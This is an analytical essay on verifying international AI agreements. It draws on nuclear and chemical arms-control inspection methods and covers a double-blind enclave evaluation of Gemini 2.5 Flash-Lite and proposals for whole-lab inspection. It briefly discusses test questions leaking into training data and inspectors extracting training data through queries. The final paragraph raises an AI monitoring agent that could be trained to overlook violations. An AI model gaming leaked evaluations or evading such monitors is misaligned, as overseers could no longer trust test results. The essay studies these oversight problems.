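The inspectors' questions need protection because a model that has seen them in training will do well whether or not it is safe. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training data of roughly half of the 31 models it examined. A tester who sends questions through a company's ordinary online service shows them to the company. For this reason, the testers who ran the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark on OpenAI's o3 model used only a "semi-private" set of questions and held back their most secret set.

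Some test questions and answers are also dangerous in themselves, such as those in the classified nuclear tests of Anthropic's models. A government will not want a foreign laboratory to read them.

### Managed access

Arms inspectors often visit places whose owners have legitimate secrets. The usual solution is managed access, a set of rules that lets the inspected party shield sensitive items while still answering the inspectors' question.

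The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most detailed rules for protecting secrets, which apply to its challenge inspections. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains that these inspections can take place at any facility, declared or undeclared, so inspectors might have to enter a missile factory or a company's research centre. The host may clear papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to checking whether samples contain substances listed in the treaty or their breakdown products, so that inspectors don't learn what else the factory makes. It may also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering them all. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to a particular room.

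The host must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has covered is unrelated to the suspected violation. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. If it refuses full access, it must try to resolve the inspectors' concern another way. It may not use its right to protect secrets to conceal a violation.

The inspectors must also start with the least intrusive methods they think will work, collect only facts that bear on the accusation and keep nothing that turns out to be irrelevant. They must finish within 84 hours unless the host agrees to an extension, and assess in their report how much access and cooperation the host gave them. The convention's confidentiality annex has the same legal force as the main text, according to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*.

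Governments have rehearsed these rules, but the IAEA has more practical experience working under restrictions. Under its standard agreement, which the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints, inspectors on routine visits may enter only "strategic points" agreed with the country beforehand. They may not operate the plant or give its staff orders. The country may send escorts, provided they don't delay the inspectors. If unusual circumstances lead a country to restrict access further, it must work out with the agency how the inspectors can still do their job, and the agency's head must report the arrangement to the board.

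The Additional Protocol, which the agency's board approved in 1997, lets inspectors into more places to look for undeclared nuclear work. Article 7 allows a country to ask for managed access for three reasons: to stop the spread of information that could help others build nuclear weapons, to meet safety and security requirements, and to protect commercial secrets. The arrangements must not prevent the agency from doing the work needed to give credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

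The United States accepted the protocol with a further exception that lets it keep inspectors away from activities of direct national security significance. It would probably want the same exception for AI, which would prevent inspectors from examining military models.

In 2004, Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see the centrifuges at its new uranium enrichment plant in Resende. It had shrouded them with panels because, it said, the design was a valuable national secret. After months of argument, the inspectors settled for seeing the pipes and valves around the machines. They could still check how much uranium went in and came out, which was what they needed to know.

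Much of this would work in an AI laboratory. A company could switch off screens showing unrelated projects and keep inspectors out of rooms where engineers were discussing new training methods. It could also limit what inspectors learn from a test to whether the model passed an agreed threshold, much as a chemical inspector may learn only whether a sample contains a listed substance.

Random selection would work less well for AI models than for chemical weapons sites. A chemical weapons programme is likely to leave traces in several buildings, but a single model can be enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a laboratory has 50 internal models and lets inspectors choose ten at random. If five are dangerous, the inspectors have about a 69% chance of choosing at least one of them. If only one is dangerous, the chance is 20%.

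Managed access works only when the secret can be separated from the thing under inspection. The chemical weapons rules let a host cover items unrelated to chemical weapons, and Brazil could hide its centrifuges because the inspectors were interested in the uranium. An AI company cannot hide the model, because the model is what the inspectors need to test.

### The Trilateral Initiative

Nuclear inspectors faced the same problem when they had to check objects they were not allowed to see. In September 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative. After the cold war the two countries had far more plutonium than they needed, and they wanted the agency to confirm that the surplus never went back into weapons. Much of the plutonium was still in weapon parts, whose shape and exact composition were secret. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the nuclear powers from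 helping other countries build nuclear weapons, and the agency's inspectors come from many countries, so they could not look at the parts or at detailed measurements of them.

The engineers' solution was an information barrier, a device that measures something secret and shows the inspector only an agreed result. The host puts a closed container into the machine, where detectors measure its radiation. A computer then checks whether the container holds plutonium, whether the mix of isotopes is suitable for weapons, and whether the mass is above an agreed minimum. For each check, the inspector sees a green light or a red one. If anybody opens the machine's cabinet during the measurement, the machine cuts its power and loses the data.

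Both sides had reason to distrust the machine, because whoever had last been alone with it could have altered it. The host feared that it might secretly record or transmit the measurements, and the inspectors feared that it would show green whatever was in the container. One remedy is to build several copies and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take apart. They can also test the machine on harmless samples whose contents they know, to check that the red light works.

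American scientists demonstrated a system of this type to Russian visitors at Los Alamos in 2000, and Russian scientists demonstrated their own prototype at Sarov in 2009. The initiative had ended in September 2002 with a draft agreement that neither country used. By then both countries had new presidents, whose governments showed less interest in the idea. The project is good evidence that the engineering was feasible, but not that rival states will adopt such a device once they have it.

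An information barrier for AI might run an agreed hacking test on a model and show the rival only whether the score was above a limit. Very little information would get out. A thousand yes-or-no results contain at most a thousand bits, while a model with a trillion eight-bit weights takes up eight trillion. But as with an attestation, a single bad result could alarm the rival.

### Marbles, cups and warheads

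A block of plutonium that had never been part of a warhead could turn all three lights green. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a stricter check in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*. The check compares an object with a genuine warhead and shows whether they match, without revealing anything about the warhead's design. In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and gives them no other information.

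They explain the idea with marbles. Suppose a host wants to prove to an inspector that two cups contain the same number of marbles, without revealing the number, which is less than 100. She puts 100 minus that number of marbles in each of two buckets. The inspector decides which cup she empties into which bucket, and then counts the marbles in the buckets. If each cup held 30 marbles, each bucket started with 70, so he finds 100 in both. He knew beforehand that an honest host's buckets would end up with 100, so he learns nothing about the 30 from the count.

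Now suppose the host is lying, and the cups contain 30 and 40. Her best plan is to put 70 marbles in one bucket and 60 in the other, and hope that the inspector pairs them the way she wants. If he does, he finds 100 in both buckets. If he pairs them the other way, he finds 90 in one and 110 in the other, and knows that she has cheated. She can't prepare the buckets in any way that gives her better than an even chance. If she prepares new buckets for each round and he chooses at random every time, his chance of catching her after n rounds is at least

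1 − 2⁻ⁿ

This is 50% after one round, 97% after five and 99.9% after ten.

In the nuclear version, two warheads replace the cups, and two sets of detectors replace the buckets. The inspector needs a good reason to believe that one of the warheads is genuine, perhaps because he picked it at random from a deployed missile. A beam of neutrons passing through a warhead leaves a pattern on the detectors behind it. This pattern would reveal the warhead's design, so the host secretly preloads the detectors with its reverse. The inspector decides which set of detectors goes behind which warhead.

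If both warheads are genuine, the beam adds the missing counts, and every detector ends up with about the same total. If one is a fake, some of the totals will be wrong and could reveal something about the design, so the method fully protects only an honest host. Glaser and his colleagues suggested detectors in which neutrons form bubbles in a gel, because a device without electronics is harder to rig or bug.

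The 2014 paper relied on computer simulations. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) describes a working system built by Sébastien Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and Francesco d'Errico. They fired neutrons through patterns of two-inch steel and aluminium cubes. When the pattern matched the reference, the detectors showed only random noise around the expected count. When the researchers rearranged the cubes, the detectors showed the difference. The experiment confirmed the physics, but with objects much simpler than a warhead.

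In an AI inspection, digital fingerprints already make it easy to compare two objects. The inspectors also need to know whether the model is dangerous. The warhead test doesn't assess danger, because everybody already knows what a warhead does. Cryptographers can prove that a hidden model produced a particular answer, but for a large model the proof takes far more computation than generating the answer.

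### A double-blind test of Gemini

Running an ordinary test inside a sealed machine takes far fewer resources. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced on 27 August 2026 that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test one of its models this way. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google was not supposed to see their questions.

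Google supplied the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes independent auditing, tested it with questions from MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, provided the program that coordinated the work.

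The tests took place in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer chip designed to hide its contents from the machine's operator. Trask and colleagues explain how this works. During manufacture, the chipmaker burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to sign messages, and the chipmaker publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time the enclave starts, it creates a temporary key with which it encrypts everything it holds in memory, so someone who removed the memory would find only scrambled data.

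Encryption would be of little use if the software inside the enclave sent the data to somebody. As each layer of software loads, the chip therefore calculates its fingerprint. The chip then signs a list of these fingerprints, called the attestation. Before sending anything secret, each party checks that the list matches the software both have agreed to run. Ideally, that software is open source, and anybody can rebuild it and get the same fingerprints.

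The full procedure has seven steps:

1. The developer gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it, and the evaluator gathers its questions and scoring code.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. The only special power this party gets is the ability to switch the enclave off.
3. Each party asks the enclave for an attestation and checks it.
4. If necessary, they exchange dummy versions of the model or the test, so that each can make sure its code will work with the other's.
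5. Each uploads its real files, and may black out secret parts of its code.
6. Each reads the other's code and decides whether to approve it. A program confirms that the blacked-out parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to one or both of them, as they have agreed.

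AVERI used questions from a reserve set that no model had processed. The questions covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI's staff decrypted the answers and graded them. The questions from Singapore were meant to draw out content that would be harmful there.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google saw neither the questions nor the answers in the 2026 pilot. This was the first trial in which both sides risked exposing confidential material. An earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, used only public material: the old GPT-2 model and five rows from a public set of biology questions.

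Trask and colleagues do not give the model's scores, so their report is evidence mainly about the method rather than Gemini. They put the extra computing required at less than 5%. Most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review, which would presumably take much longer between the United States and China.

### What the pilot leaves open

The evaluators had to trust Google more than the seven steps suggest. Google's model relied on some proprietary code that AVERI could not inspect and the program could not check against the approved list. Rewriting the model to use only open-source code would have been too much work, and AVERI accepted this. Outsiders also could not fully rebuild Google's enclave software, because doing so requires private signing keys. And Google's own services signed and checked the attestation.

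These compromises were reasonable for an evaluator that mainly wanted to keep its questions out of Google's training data. Google had little to gain from cheating on a test of a small model and would have been badly embarrassed if caught. Beijing could not accept the same compromises in a test of an American model it feared.

Trask and colleagues say that an enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chipmaker do not collude against them. In the pilot, the developer was also the cloud company, and the chips came from Intel and Nvidia. All three are American companies, and the US government can give them orders. The US government would face the same problem with a Chinese laboratory that used Chinese chips. A state with enough money, skill and physical access to the machine may be able to defeat an enclave.

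The two governments could use the same remedy as for information barriers, buying a batch of identical machines and choosing at random which to use and which to take apart. But an AI chip contains billions of tiny components, and Baker and colleagues list checking a scanned chip against its published design as an open research problem. They also think somebody would have to develop dedicated security hardware that outside experts could examine, and then get it into the leading AI chips.

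Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was also easy to test this way because it is one of Google's smaller models and ran on a single Nvidia chip in the pilot. The largest models have more than a trillion weights and need many chips. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to clusters with encrypted connections.

In the pilot, the evaluators only sent questions and read the answers, which is the shallowest kind of testing. In principle, inspectors could also use an enclave to retrain a model or study its internal workings without holding a copy of the weights. This could offer the depth of white-box access with much less risk of theft.

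Hiding the questions from the laboratory creates two further problems. If the laboratory can't see the questions or the answers, it can't repair the faults they reveal, so the inspectors would have to show it some examples and then stop using those questions. The laboratory also can't tell an honest safety test from an attempt to steal. A dishonest inspector could ask questions designed to make the model recite confidential training data, or collect thousands of good answers and use them to train another model. The inspectors could reduce this danger by letting only scores leave the enclave, but then someone would have to make sure that a program could grade the answers reliably.

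### Opening the whole laboratory

Some people think all this engineering is unnecessary. In August 2026, AI Frontiers published a proposal for whole-lab inspection, which would put American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading companies. The inspectors could see as much as a company's own head of security but could not change anything. Many companies already log most of what their staff do, so giving inspectors this access might be fairly simple. AI agents could help them search the logs for violations.

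To enforce an agreed slowdown, inspectors would look for forbidden training runs, or for AI systems designing their successors with little human supervision. An enclave is poorly suited to this because it can test only the files someone puts into it.

According to the proposal, inspections would expose little that states can't already steal. Employees move between companies and discuss discoveries on internal message boards. A government can bribe or threaten them, break into a company's computers or hide spyware in its hardware. AI Frontiers argues that giving inspectors wide access "wouldn't represent much of a change from the status quo".

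In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Over about a year, he had uploaded more than a thousand confidential files about Google's AI computers to his personal account. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, concluded that companies could not yet protect their models' weights against the most capable state hackers, and that doing so would take years.

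But a company that is vulnerable to theft has not necessarily lost all its secrets. American officials accuse Chinese companies of training models on the answers of American ones, and a company that already had the weights would have no need to do this. Ding's files described the hardware and software Google uses to train its models, but prosecutors did not accuse him of taking the models' weights.

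Theft is also slower and less complete than inspection. Spies get whatever they can reach and may not understand it, whereas inspectors would see current work and could ask the engineers to explain it. If spies usually obtain discoveries a year after a laboratory makes them, learning them immediately would be worth almost as much to the rival as tripling its computing power, based on the estimate that Bucknall and colleagues cite. The company can also improve its defences against spies, but under whole-lab inspection it would have to let the inspectors read its files.

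Being ahead matters less while both countries keep to an agreement to slow down, which could support AI Frontiers' argument. But if the agreement collapsed, each country would keep what its inspectors had learned, and the one that had been behind would have gained more. American companies would therefore have a stronger reason to object, at least while they were in the lead.

The proposal also compares whole-lab inspection to the arms treaties under which American and Russian inspectors entered each other's military bases and counted warheads. These inspections continued through periods of serious mistrust. Under New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, the two countries carried out 328 inspections between 2011 and 2020.

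However, these inspections were much narrower than what AI Frontiers proposes. When inspectors counted the warheads on a missile, the host could cover them to hide what they looked like. If the host said that an object was not nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector. The treaty gave them no right to read design documents or the weapons laboratories' internal messages. It is a good precedent for letting a rival's inspectors onto a sensitive site, but it used managed access, in which the host limits what inspectors can see. Inspectors couldn't build a warhead from counting covered ones, so the risk was smaller than it would be with an AI laboratory, where an inspector who copies the code and weights can run the model.

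The strongest argument for whole-lab inspection is that people who work in a laboratory every day may notice what enclaves are least able to detect, such as an undeclared model or a team that never seems to appear in the records. Leading American companies have already accepted outsiders on similar terms, such as METR's team at Anthropic. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on every frontier company to do the same. It asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, that AI companies neither own nor govern them, and that no payment depend on their findings. However, the evaluators companies now admit do not work for a rival government.

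The two approaches could be combined. A team that both governments had approved could work inside the laboratory, look for undeclared models and check that the right ones went into the enclave. Its members would use the laboratory's computers and leave their notes there, and the rival government would receive only the agreed results. The weights are far too large to memorise, but an expert could still remember a training method after hearing it once. The access agreement could keep inspectors out of technical meetings and bar them from working for a competitor for some years, though the employment ban would be hard to enforce once they had returned to China or the United States.

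An AI model might do some of the reading instead. AI Frontiers already expects AI agents to search the companies' records. If the agent ran inside an enclave, it could read every message and log and release only suspected violations, so no foreign inspector would have to see the rest. Nobody has shown that an agent can do this reliably when a company is trying to deceive it. The two governments would also have to agree on a model, and each would suspect the other of training it to overlook violations.
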